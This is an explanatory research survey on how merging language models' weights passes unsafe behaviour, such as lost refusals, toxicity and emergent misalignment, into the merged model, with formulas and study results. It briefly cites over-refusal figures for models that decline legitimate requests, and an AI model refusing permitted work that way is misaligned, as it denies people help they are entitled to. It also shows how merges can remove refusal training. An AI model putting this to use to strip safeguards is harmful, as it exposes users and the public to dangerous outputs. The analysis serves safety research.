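# Inheritance of misaligned traits and safety failures by merged language models

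## How language models are merged and how their safety is scored

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network turns input into output. It involves no further training. Developers of large language models use merging to combine separately trained skills in one model. One question for AI safety is how much of one original model's bad behaviour the merged model inherits. The merged model might show the behaviour in full, show a weaker form of it in proportion to that model's share of the merge, or behave in ways that none of the original models did.

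A language model begins as a base model, which its developers pretrain on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations, worked mathematics or medical questions, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Refusal, which means declining harmful requests, also comes mostly from fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on dangerous questions paired with answers that decline. A fine-tune has the same architecture as its base, and most of its weights barely change. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002. A merge is a model computed from the weights of several such models, which are called its parents.

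The main attraction of merging is that it saves computing power and hardware. Someone with a good mathematics model and a good coding model could run both, but each needs its own storage and hardware. Training one model on both datasets takes computing power and access to all the data at once, which outsiders rarely have. A merge needs only the weights, so people can and do merge models whose training data they have never seen. The merged model needs no more computing power to run than one parent. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that can merge models on a laptop without a graphics processor, and that people have used to merge thousands of models.

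### Why the parents need a common ancestor

Averaging two arbitrary networks usually produces a useless one, even if both work well, because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. These units do the intermediate calculations in each layer, and shuffling them doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as the connections are rewired to match. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count $(n!)^L$ equivalent arrangements for a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units. Two networks trained from scratch end up with unrelated arrangements, so the fifth unit might respond to negation in one and French verbs in the other, and averaging them gives a unit that does neither job. Fine-tunes of one base avoid the problem because each unit largely keeps the role it acquired in pretraining.

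To check whether two models are compatible, researchers move along the straight line between their weights and measure the loss (the prediction error) at each point. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse endpoint. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are "linearly mode connected", and Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for this. They also give a bound on the damage from averaging:

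$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parents' weights, and $K$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Parents that have moved little from a common base lie close together, which keeps the right-hand side small. This guarantee covers only the loss, which researchers usually measure on ordinary text or task data, where harmful requests are rare. A merged model could therefore keep that loss low and still stop refusing them.

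### The merging rules

The simplest rule is linear interpolation. For parents A and B,

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the mixing weight of parent B. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the merge is a plain average, which practitioners call a uniform soup. Software applies the formula to each block of weights separately, as *SimMerge* (2026) describes, so the mixing weight can also vary with depth. *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Portuguese models, used a gradient of values in some layers and an even split in the others.

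Task arithmetic works with changes instead of whole models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a fine-tune's task vector as its weights minus those of its base, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and added task vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

If the $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the parents. If two parents instead each have $\lambda = 1$, the merge carries both sets of changes at full strength and generally lies off the line between the parents. A negative $\lambda$ subtracts a behaviour.

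The choice of base model affects safety more than the formula suggests. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a chat model with refusal training as the base and adds the task vector of a domain expert. If the expert's developers started from the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model, this vector (expert minus chat model) equals the expert's changes to the pretrained model minus the chat model's changes. Adding it at $\lambda = 0.5$ then adds half of the expert's changes and removes half of the changes that taught the chat model to refuse.

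SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc instead of a straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\theta_A \sin((1-t)\Omega) + \theta_B \sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

$\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors, and $t$ plays the same role as $\lambda$. Linear interpolation between vectors that point in different directions shortens the merged vector near the midpoint, and SLERP avoids this by following an arc. When $\Omega$ is small, the coefficients of A and B are almost exactly $1-t$ and $t$, so SLERP gives nearly the same result as linear interpolation for light fine-tunes of one base model. When Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with a chat model, both descended from Llama 2 7B, the linear merge answered 39.1% of US medical licensing questions correctly and the SLERP merge 39.2%.

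Averaging can shrink a change that matters to one parent if the same weight barely changed in another parent, or changed in the opposite direction. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge), described in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), addresses this in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes (the top 20% by default) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with that sign, multiplies the result by a scale $\lambda$ (1 by default), and adds it to the base.

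Here is a made-up example with four weights, in thousandths, where trimming keeps three changes out of four:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A's change | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Parent B's change | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| A after trimming | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |
| B after trimming | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | + |
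| TIES merge | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Plain average | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.15 |

The parents change weight 2 in opposite directions. TIES keeps all of B's change because it is larger and discards A's, whereas a plain average would change the weight by +0.2. If A is a safe chat model whose refusals depended on lowering that weight, the TIES merge entirely loses that change's contribution to them.

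DARE (drop and rescale), introduced by Yu and colleagues, removes part of each task vector before another method combines them. It sets each weight change to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the expected output of each linear step unchanged. At $p = 0.9$, it removes about nine changes in ten and multiplies the rest by ten. Fine-tuned models mostly keep their skills, and the largest ones do so even at $p = 0.99$. DARE fails when the changes are large, as after long continued pretraining, where they reach about 0.03. Because the dropping is random, merging the same parents twice with DARE produces two different models.

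Many fine-tunes are shared as LoRA adapters rather than full models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + UV$. The product $UV$ is a task vector for that matrix, so adapters can be merged as before, giving $W + \sum_i \lambda_i U_i V_i$. Averaging the $U$s and the $V$s separately gives a different model, because $\tfrac{1}{4}(U_1+U_2)(V_1+V_2)$ contains the cross terms $U_1V_2$ and $U_2V_1$, which come from neither parent.

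### Merging in released models

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses, gives the fullest account of merging by a developer. Cohere started from one instruction-following model and trained six experts from it: code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved documents. It averaged the six with hand-tuned weights, trained six more experts from the average, and averaged again. Scores fell by only 1.8% on average compared with the experts'. Raising an expert's weight usually raised the scores in its domain, while the losses elsewhere were "much less predictable". Averaging the safety expert with the other five could therefore weaken its effect. Cohere trained the merged model further before release, and it credits this last round with the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully.

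The Accio Team's *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model for office work. The team made it by averaging two expert models equally, one for long tasks and one for shorter tasks, and then training the result further. Before that extra training, the average beat both parents on two benchmarks, scored between them on a third, and did slightly worse than the stronger parent on a fourth. So even for ordinary skills, how a merge compares with its parents depends on the test. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) also reports training separate experts, merging them and training the result further, for a 560-billion-parameter model. The parents can also be very similar, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), whose developers trained three runs from one checkpoint, varying only the data order and learning-rate settings. They released the plain average of the three, which outscored each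 run on a mathematics test.

Not everyone finds merging worthwhile. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several merges of late checkpoints brought small gains along with small losses in English, and that the developers kept the unmerged model. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) lists merging, sequential reinforcement learning and distillation as ways to combine expert models, and notes that merging often gives weaker results.

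Cohere, the Accio Team and the LongCat developers all trained their models after merging, so the safety of the finished models is poor evidence of what a merged model inherits. That evidence has to come from experiments on merged models before further training.

### Two kinds of unsafe parent

Researchers use the word "misaligned" for two quite different sorts of model.

Hammoud and colleagues use "misaligned" for models that often fail to refuse dangerous requests. Their unsafe parent models include OpenBioLLM, a biology model, and MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics model. These models' compliance with dangerous requests is no reason to expect malice in their answers to ordinary questions. They may never have been trained to refuse, or later training may have weakened their refusals. Earlier work that Hammoud and colleagues cite shows that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

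The other sort of model has learned the bad behaviour itself. Ilharco and colleagues deliberately made one by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. In emergent misalignment, a broader case, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions.

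The difference should matter in a merge. A parent that never had refusal training may have no harmful tendency of its own, but it weakens the safe parent's refusals by taking up a share of the merged weights. A toxic or emergently misaligned parent also contributes a tendency towards harm. Results on OpenBioLLM are therefore weak evidence about whether a malicious disposition survives merging, and results on malicious parents are weak evidence about the effect of merging in a model that only lacks refusal training.

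### The usual scores

The safe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model responds safely. Hammoud and colleagues gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label every answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 97.9% and OpenBioLLM 48.3%. The harmful-response rate is the share of these requests that a model answers, so a lower rate is safer. Papers often call it the attack success rate, even when the prompts are plain requests.

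Neither score suits a parent with emergent misalignment, because its worrying behaviour appears in answers to harmless questions. For such models, researchers use a misalignment rate. They ask harmless open-ended questions, have a judge model grade the answers for malice or bad values, and report the share graded as misaligned, usually after discarding incoherent answers. A model without refusal training can have a high harmful-response rate and a misalignment rate near zero.

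A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safe-answer rate, so careful evaluations also count refusals of legitimate requests. *Command A* reports that Gemma 2 9B had the best safety score in its comparison, 87.3%, but refused 24.1% of the legitimate requests in Cohere's internal test. The Command A model scored 70.4% on safety and refused 7.1% of the legitimate requests. All these scores come from automatic judges, which make mistakes.

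### Inherited share and retention

Raw rates are hard to compare across experiments, because the parents differ. The inherited share puts them on one scale. With $S$ for the safe-answer rate,

$$\text{inherited share} = \frac{S_{\text{safest parent}} - S_{\text{merge}}}{S_{\text{safest parent}} - S_{\text{least safe parent}}}$$

A share of 0 means the merge is as safe as its safest parent, and a share of 1 means it is only as safe as its least safe parent. For example, Hammoud and colleagues made a TIES merge of Mistral 7B Instruct (91.5% safe answers) and MAmmoTH (64.8%). The merge gave 72.7% safe answers, so its inherited share is (91.5 − 72.7)/(91.5 − 64.8), or 0.70. Where a paper gives harmful-response rates, $S$ is 1 minus the rate.

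An averaged model's weights lie partway between those of its parents, so one might expect its behaviour to lie partway too, with an inherited share equal to the unsafe parent's mixing weight. Relative to this baseline, the unsafe behaviour is *dominant* if the inherited share is well above the mixing weight, say 0.9 in an even merge of two models, and *diluted* if the share is about equal to the mixing weight or lower. A share above 1 means that the merge is *worse than every parent*, and a negative share means that it is safer than all of them. The 0.70 above does not by itself show dominance, because Hammoud and colleagues chose the merge settings for accuracy rather than fixing an even split.

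All of these outcomes can occur within one family of models. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports harmful-response rates for numbered domain experts built on Llama 3.1 8B, and for pairs of them merged by task arithmetic. The table gives the rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the inherited shares calculated from them. It also gives the inherited shares on another test, WildGuard.

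| Experts merged | Parents' rates, HarmBench | Merge's rate, HarmBench | Inherited share, HarmBench | Inherited share, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 66.9%, 55.0% | 71.9% | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| 2 and 4 | 63.4%, 18.4% | 45.9% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 4 | 66.9%, 18.4% | 13.8% | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Merging experts 1 and 3 produces a model less safe than either, while merging experts 1 and 4 produces one safer than both. For the merge of experts 2 and 4, the inherited share is above 0.5 on HarmBench and below 0.5 on WildGuard. If the two experts were weighted equally, unsafe behaviour would look mildly dominant on the first test and diluted on the second, so these labels apply to a merge only on a given test. When the parents have similar scores, small differences in the raw rates also change the inherited share sharply. On WildGuard, experts 1 and 3 are only 3.5 percentage points apart,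 and a merge 1.7 points worse than the less safe of them gets a share of 1.49. The raw rates are more informative for parents that close.

Retention is a simpler measure. It is a behaviour's rate in the merged model divided by its rate in the parent that had it. If a parent gives misaligned answers 40% of the time and the merged model does so 10% of the time, retention is 0.25. Retention can be misleading because it ignores how often the other parents show the behaviour. If merging the toxic GPT-2 with the original produced a model as toxic as the original, at 4.8%, the inherited share would be 0, but retention would be 4.8/57, or about 0.08. The two measures agree only when the safe parent's rate is close to zero.

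## What averaging weights should do to a trait

Merging averages weights, but a model's probability of complying with a harmful request rarely changes linearly with its weights. There is therefore little reason to expect the inherited share of a trait to equal the mixing weight, though this is a convenient baseline. A better first guess is that the log-odds of complying change linearly with the weights. Predictions based on this assumption need testing, since real networks satisfy it only approximately.

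### From weights to log-odds

If a model complies with a request with probability $p$, its odds of complying are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% is a log-odds of 0, 90% is about 2.2, and 1% is about −4.6. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models degrade under load, gives the usual reason for using log-odds, which is that a sum of separate contributions can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, while log-odds can take any value. Adding $\Delta$ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta}$.

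Log-odds also fit the way a language model produces text. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the only choice is between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, the log-odds of complying are the compliant token's logit minus the refusal token's logit.

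Take a single harmful request, and let $z(\theta)$ be the log-odds that a model with weights $\theta$ complies. For small changes from the base model,

$$z(\theta) \approx z(\theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta - \theta_{\text{base}})^{\top} g$$

where the gradient $g$ gives the change in $z$ per unit change in each weight. Now substitute $\theta_{\text{merge}} = (1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B$, where $\lambda$ is the mixing weight of the unsafe parent B. Because the two shares sum to 1, the base model and the gradient drop out:

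$$z_{\text{merge}} \approx (1-\lambda)\,z_A + \lambda\,z_B$$

Testing the two parents is enough to predict the merge's log-odds, which are the weighted average of the parents' log-odds. The merge's odds are therefore $\text{odds}_A^{\,1-\lambda} \times \text{odds}_B^{\,\lambda}$.

### One unsafe parent, two partners

Suppose the unsafe parent complies 90% of the time (odds of 9) and the safe parent 1% of the time (odds of 1/99). An equal merge has odds of $\sqrt{9/99} \approx 0.30$, or a compliance rate of about 23%. The rate passes 50% only when the unsafe parent has about 68% of the weight. If the safe parent instead complies 30% of the time, an equal merge complies about 66% of the time, and the rate passes 50% when the unsafe parent has about 28% of the weight.

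| Unsafe parent's mixing weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, safer parent at 1% | 1% | 5% | 23% | 62% | 90% |
| Inherited share | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Compliance, safer parent at 30% | 30% | 48% | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| Inherited share | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 |

In the equal merges, the same unsafe parent's behaviour looks diluted with the first partner and mildly dominant with the second. The parent whose log-odds are further from zero has more influence on the result. The log-odds are −4.6 for a parent at 1% and 2.2 for a parent at 90%.

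Differences between very low compliance rates therefore matter a good deal. If the safe parent complies 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the predicted rate for the equal merge falls from 23% to 9%. A safety test can easily miss the difference between 0.1% and 1%. With 300 requests and one answer to each, a parent that complies 1% of the time gives about three harmful answers, while one that complies 0.1% of the time usually gives none.

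The prediction changes when the coefficients do not sum to 1, as when task arithmetic adds two task vectors at full strength. The log-odds are then $z_A + z_B - z_{\text{base}}$. Suppose a base chat model complies 1% of the time and two experts trained from it each comply 10% of the time. Each expert has 11 times the base's odds of complying, so adding both task vectors multiplies the odds by 121, and the merge complies 55% of the time. A merge can thus be far less safe than either parent even if the log-odds are linear.

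### Whole output distributions

A model chooses among thousands of possible next words, and the same reasoning covers all of them. If every logit changes linearly with the weights, the merge's probability for a word $y$ is

$$p_{\text{merge}}(y) = \frac{p_A(y)^{1-\lambda}\,p_B(y)^{\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean. An arithmetic mean, $(1-\lambda)p_A(y) + \lambda p_B(y)$, would correspond to picking one parent at random for each word. *Methods to integrate a language model with semantic information* (2008) describes both rules for combining the outputs of two word predictors, and notes that the geometric mean is high only where both predictors give a high probability. Statisticians call the two rules logarithmic and linear pooling. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives both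 by minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The two means can differ sharply. Suppose a safe parent begins its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 1% and "That" 9%, while an unsafe parent has the first two figures reversed:

| First word | Safe parent | Unsafe parent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
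| "Sorry" | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 34% |
| "Sure" | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 34% |
| "That" | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |

Under the geometric mean, an opening that both parents seldom use becomes almost as common as the openings each parent uses most. Averaging can therefore make a compromise much more common than it was in either parent, which may matter for a merged model's goals as well as its wording.

### Averaging over many requests

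The log-odds formula applies to one request at a time, whereas a harmful-response rate is an average over hundreds. The rate can therefore rise smoothly with the mixing weight even if the merge switches fairly abruptly from refusing to complying on each request. Suppose the parents' log-odds of complying with one request are −10 and +10. The merge's probability of complying then rises from 10% to 90% while the mixing weight increases by only 0.22. Other requests switch at other weights, and if the switching points are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the average rate rises almost steadily over that range. *Instruction Capacity* handles such variation by giving each group of observations its own random shift in log-odds and averaging over the shifts.

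The parents' overall compliance rates are also not enough to predict the merged model's rate, because the formula averages log-odds separately for each request. The 23% figure assumed that the unsafe parent complies 90% of the time with every request. Suppose it instead complies 99.9% of the time with nine requests in ten and 0.1% of the time with the tenth. Its overall rate is still about 90%, but the predicted overall rate for an equal merge with a parent that complies 1% of the time with every request rises to about 68%. A proper test of the formula therefore needs each parent's log-odds on each request, estimated from many sampled answers or from the models' probabilities.

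When parents refuse different requests, a merge's overall compliance rate can fall outside the range of its parents' rates. Suppose a test has two equally common kinds of request. Parent A complies with the first kind 99% of the time and the second kind 40% of the time, and parent B does the reverse. Each parent complies with 69.5% of requests overall, but under linear log-odds their equal merge complies with 89% of each kind. If the rates are 1% and 60% instead, each parent complies with 30.5% overall and the merge with 11%. So a merge that scores worse or better than both parents, as some of the Llama 3.1 8B merges did, is not by itself evidence against linear log-odds.

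### What breaks the prediction

The derivation ignored curvature, meaning that the gradient itself changes as the weights change. Including second-order terms gives the approximate error of the weighted average:

$$z_{\text{merge}} - \big[(1-\lambda)z_A + \lambda z_B\big] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\,d^{\top} H d$$

Here $d = \theta_B - \theta_A$ is the difference between the parents' weights, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $z$. The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is zero at either parent and largest in an equal merge. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this form with additional third-order terms.

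The error grows with the square of the distance between the parents. Long continued pretraining can change weights about fifteen times as much as typical fine-tuning. If all the differences between the parents grew by that factor without changing direction, and the curvature stayed the same, the error would grow 225-fold. The formula is therefore a poor fit for parents that have moved far from their base.

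Part of the error comes from an interaction between the two task vectors. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give an exact expression for it. For two weight changes $u$ and $v$, the interaction is what remains after subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect:

$$I(u,v) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 u^{\top} H(\theta_{\text{base}} + su + rv)\,v \; dr\,ds, \qquad |I(u,v)| \le K\,\|u\|\,\|v\|$$

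where $K$ is the largest curvature in the region. They state this for a loss, but the algebra holds for any function that is smooth enough, including log-odds. The interaction can go either way, since the second-order expansion in *DisTaC* (2025) leaves the sign of the cross-term open. A modest error has visible effects. In the equal merge with a predicted rate of 23%, one unit of log-odds in either direction would change the rate to 10% or 45%.

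Ji and colleagues show that task vectors can interact even when they are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), because $u^{\top}v = 0$ does not imply $u^{\top}Hv = 0$. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses orthogonality as a training target and reports better merges. It argues that orthogonality and non-interference have a common cause, which would make orthogonality a useful sign of compatible parents but not a guarantee.

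Merges can also fail without any interaction. In a small example by Ji and colleagues, one expert gains a point on its own task and loses two on the other, and the second expert does the reverse. Adding or averaging them leaves performance on both tasks worse than the base model's. A coding expert could weaken a merged model's refusals in this way if its training had already weakened its own. Ji and colleagues also tested averaging on experts made by randomly perturbing a model's weights and keeping the perturbations that helped on a task. Across five models of at least 1.5 billion parameters, an equal average of two such experts did better than the base on both tasks in 26.9% of cases and worse on at least one task in 57.9%. The experts were close to the base and to each other, so closeness alone was not enough to preserve their skills.

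Long answers cause a different problem, because the network has no single logit for "complies". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it (*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, 2025). If a compliant first word nearly always leads to a compliant answer, the formula can be applied to that word. If the model can still refuse later, the formula applies at each point where it could do so, and the resulting probabilities are multiplied. Suppose an answer has three equally important decision points, and the parents' overall compliance rates are again 1% and 90%. The parents then continue towards compliance at each point with probabilities of about 22% and 97%. The equal merge does so with a probability of about 73%, which makes its overall rate 40% instead of 23%. Even perfectly linear logits therefore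 don't guarantee linear log-odds for whole answers.

### Evidence for approximate linearity

Early evidence came mostly from image models. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the gradient at the base model explains merging in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They summed the task vectors of eight image-classification tasks, scaled the sum, and added it to both the real network and its first-order approximation. In the smallest version of CLIP they tested, the real merge averaged 71.4% accuracy and the approximation 57.1%, compared with 48.4% before merging. In the largest, the figures were 85.1% and 75.2%. The gap means the Taylor step in the derivation fails for these models.

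Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, weight disentanglement, under which each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. CLIP nearly met this condition close to the base model, but interference between tasks grew once the coefficients passed 1. The condition gives limited reassurance about safety because it assumes the tasks have separate inputs, but a safe parent and an unsafe one respond differently to the same harmful requests.

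The averaging formula can hold even if the Taylor step fails, because it requires only that the outputs change linearly between the two parents. Zhou and colleagues found that this is approximately true. They compared a merged model's internal activations, layer by layer, with the weighted average of its parents' activations. The two nearly matched in direction and length, a pattern they named cross-task linearity. It appeared in small image networks, vision transformers and T5, an older text model. The last layer's activations are the logits, so at that layer the pattern amounts to the assumption behind the formula. Longer pretraining strengthened the pattern, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. They left large language models to future work.

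Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, later tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and translation. In both single fine-tunes and merges, individual layers and the attention and feed-forward blocks within them responded almost linearly to changes in their own weights, but the whole models did not. Nonlinearity can build up across a model because each layer works on the output of the one before. If one layer multiplies a signal by $1+a$ and the next by $1+b$, the result contains the product $ab$, and such products can accumulate over dozens of layers. This is the most direct evidence from large language models against taking the formula literally.

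Other work on language models supports smooth change, which is weaker than linearity. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* interpolated the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model, to make 36 new models on a regular grid. The models' log-probabilities for 10,000 texts changed continuously across the grid. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found no sharp loss barriers between base models and their post-trained versions. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) proves that performance changes in one direction along the line between two such models, but the proof assumes linear interpolation, so it isn't independent support.

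Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) ran the closest test on refusals in *SLIM*. They merged eight experts built on Gemma 2 9B, and separately eight built on Llama 3.1 8B, and used a formula to predict each merge's average score across five domains, including refusal of HarmBench requests. The formula has one term for each expert and one for each pair, and they fitted it to the eight experts and the 28 equal-weight pairs. For 150 new mixtures of all eight experts, its average error was 1.9 points out of 100 on Gemma and 1.1 on Llama. The fit was much worse in some domains, and for mathematics on Gemma the predicted and measured rankings were negatively correlated (−0.24).

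Each of these pair terms is four times the gap between the equal merge's score and the average of its parents' scores. If log-odds are perfectly linear, parents with compliance rates of 1% and 90% give an equal merge with a rate of 23%. The plain average is 45.5%, so the pair term is about −89 points. These pair terms are therefore not evidence of interacting task vectors. An earlier method, MAP, comes closer to the log-odds model because it passes a formula with pair terms through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into probabilities. With the same number of evaluations, Jeong and colleagues got better merges from their own method than from MAP, but the two methods used measurements of different mixtures, so the comparison doesn't show which formula fits better. A direct test would measure the log-odds of complying for each request at several mixing weights and check whether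 they fall on a straight line.

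## Merges of one unsafe model with safe ones

The idea that one unsafe parent is enough to ruin a merge comes from Hammoud and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Their measurements are more mixed, with an inherited share of 0.70 in one merge and only 0.17 in another. Later experiments, which fixed the mixing weights in advance, suggest that the result depends a lot on how safe the other parent was before merging.

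### The hand-tuned merges

Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral 7B Instruct with MAmmoTH, the science and mathematics model, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with OpenBioLLM, the biology model. Both Instruct models are chat models with refusal training. Each model tested answered 1,733 unsafe prompts once, always choosing the most probable next token. The prompts came from the test set of BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels.

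They tuned the merges by hand, trying nine settings each for TIES and for DARE-TIES, which applies DARE first: mixing weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, each combined with keeping a quarter, half or all of the expert's weight changes. For SLERP they tried ten mixing weights. From each set they reported the merge with the highest accuracy in the expert's subject, regardless of safety. The table gives the safe-answer rates, with the inherited shares calculated from them in brackets. The last row is a three-parent merge that also includes WizardMath, another mathematics model.

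| Parents and their safe-answer rates | TIES | DARE-TIES | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5%, MAmmoTH 64.8% | 72.7% (0.70) | 72.9% (0.70) | 75.1% (0.61) |
| Llama 3 97.9%, OpenBioLLM 48.3% | 89.3% (0.17) | 89.3% (0.17) | 82.3% (0.31) |
| Mistral 91.6%, WizardMath 80.0%, MAmmoTH 65.0% | 76.5% (0.57) | 72.8% (0.71) | not possible |

The merges lost safety, as the title says, but "spoils the bunch" overstates the loss. None of the shares is close to 1, and the Llama merges stayed much closer to their safe parent. Even at a share of 0.17, though, harmful answers were five times as common as in Llama 3, at 10.7% compared with 2.1%. The merging rule also mattered. The TIES and SLERP merges of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM were both 74.1% accurate on biology questions, but their safe-answer rates differed by seven points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer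 the safer one.

In the paper's appendix, Hammoud and colleagues list the mixing weights they tried but not the ones they chose, so the results can't show whether safety falls in proportion to the unsafe parent's weight.

For the Llama pair, TIES and DARE-TIES gave the same safety score and the same accuracy, so they may have produced the same model. With a single expert there are no sign conflicts to settle, and the two methods produce identical models whenever they keep all of the expert's changes. If they did so here, the merge lies on the straight line between its parents, and its mixing weight was 0.25 or 0.5, because a weight of 1 would reproduce OpenBioLLM. In that case, the share of 0.17 is below both possible weights, so merging diluted the unsafe behaviour. Averaging the parents' log-odds would predict 94.6% safe answers at a weight of 0.25 and 86.8% at 0.5, and the measured 89.3%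 falls between them. The Mistral pair's results give no similar clue to the mixing weight.

The best support for the title of Hammoud and colleagues' paper is their test of mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a public merge that someone else had built from seven models with DARE. It had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. The seven parents gave safe answers between 61.8% and 93.0% of the time, but the merge did so only 53.0% of the time, an inherited share of 1.28. However, three of the parents scored about 62%, so the merge didn't really combine one unsafe model with safe ones. Hammoud and colleagues also report that the merge wasn't consistently more capable than its parents.

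### Unsafe because they never had the safety training

Adding an expert's task vector to a chat model removes some of the refusal training if the expert started from the raw pretrained model, as both of these experts did. The developer aaditya's model card, *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, lists the pretrained Llama 3 8B as the starting point, not the Instruct version. TIGER-Lab's card for the MAmmoTH family, *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*, lists the original Mistral model as the base, and the paper on the same models, *MAmmoTH2* (2024), confirms this.

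Neither two-parent merge tests a malicious parent, because the developers of both expert models had ordinary aims. Their documented training recipes aim to improve performance in medicine or mathematics. OpenBioLLM's training also included a general dataset of ranked answers, which may have taught it to refuse some requests, but it still answered about half of the unsafe prompts harmfully.

The two Mistral models may also have different bases. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists the chat model's base as version 0.2 of Mistral 7B, which handles longer texts than version 0.1 and uses a different setting for encoding the positions of words. *MAmmoTH2* cites the original 2023 release. If its developers used version 0.1, MAmmoTH's task vector also contains the difference between two pretrained models. MAmmoTH's training was also long, with two passes over ten million question-and-answer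 pairs, or about 5 billion tokens, whereas OpenBioLLM's developers trained a LoRA adapter. These differences could help explain why the Mistral merges lost more of their safety, but nobody has separated their effects from that of the unknown mixing weights.

The simplest parent without safety training is the pretrained model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with their pretrained bases, at mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, safety scores fell as the base's weight increased, then levelled off near the base's own score. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The stable WMDP scores are weak reassurance, because the test measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse to share it.

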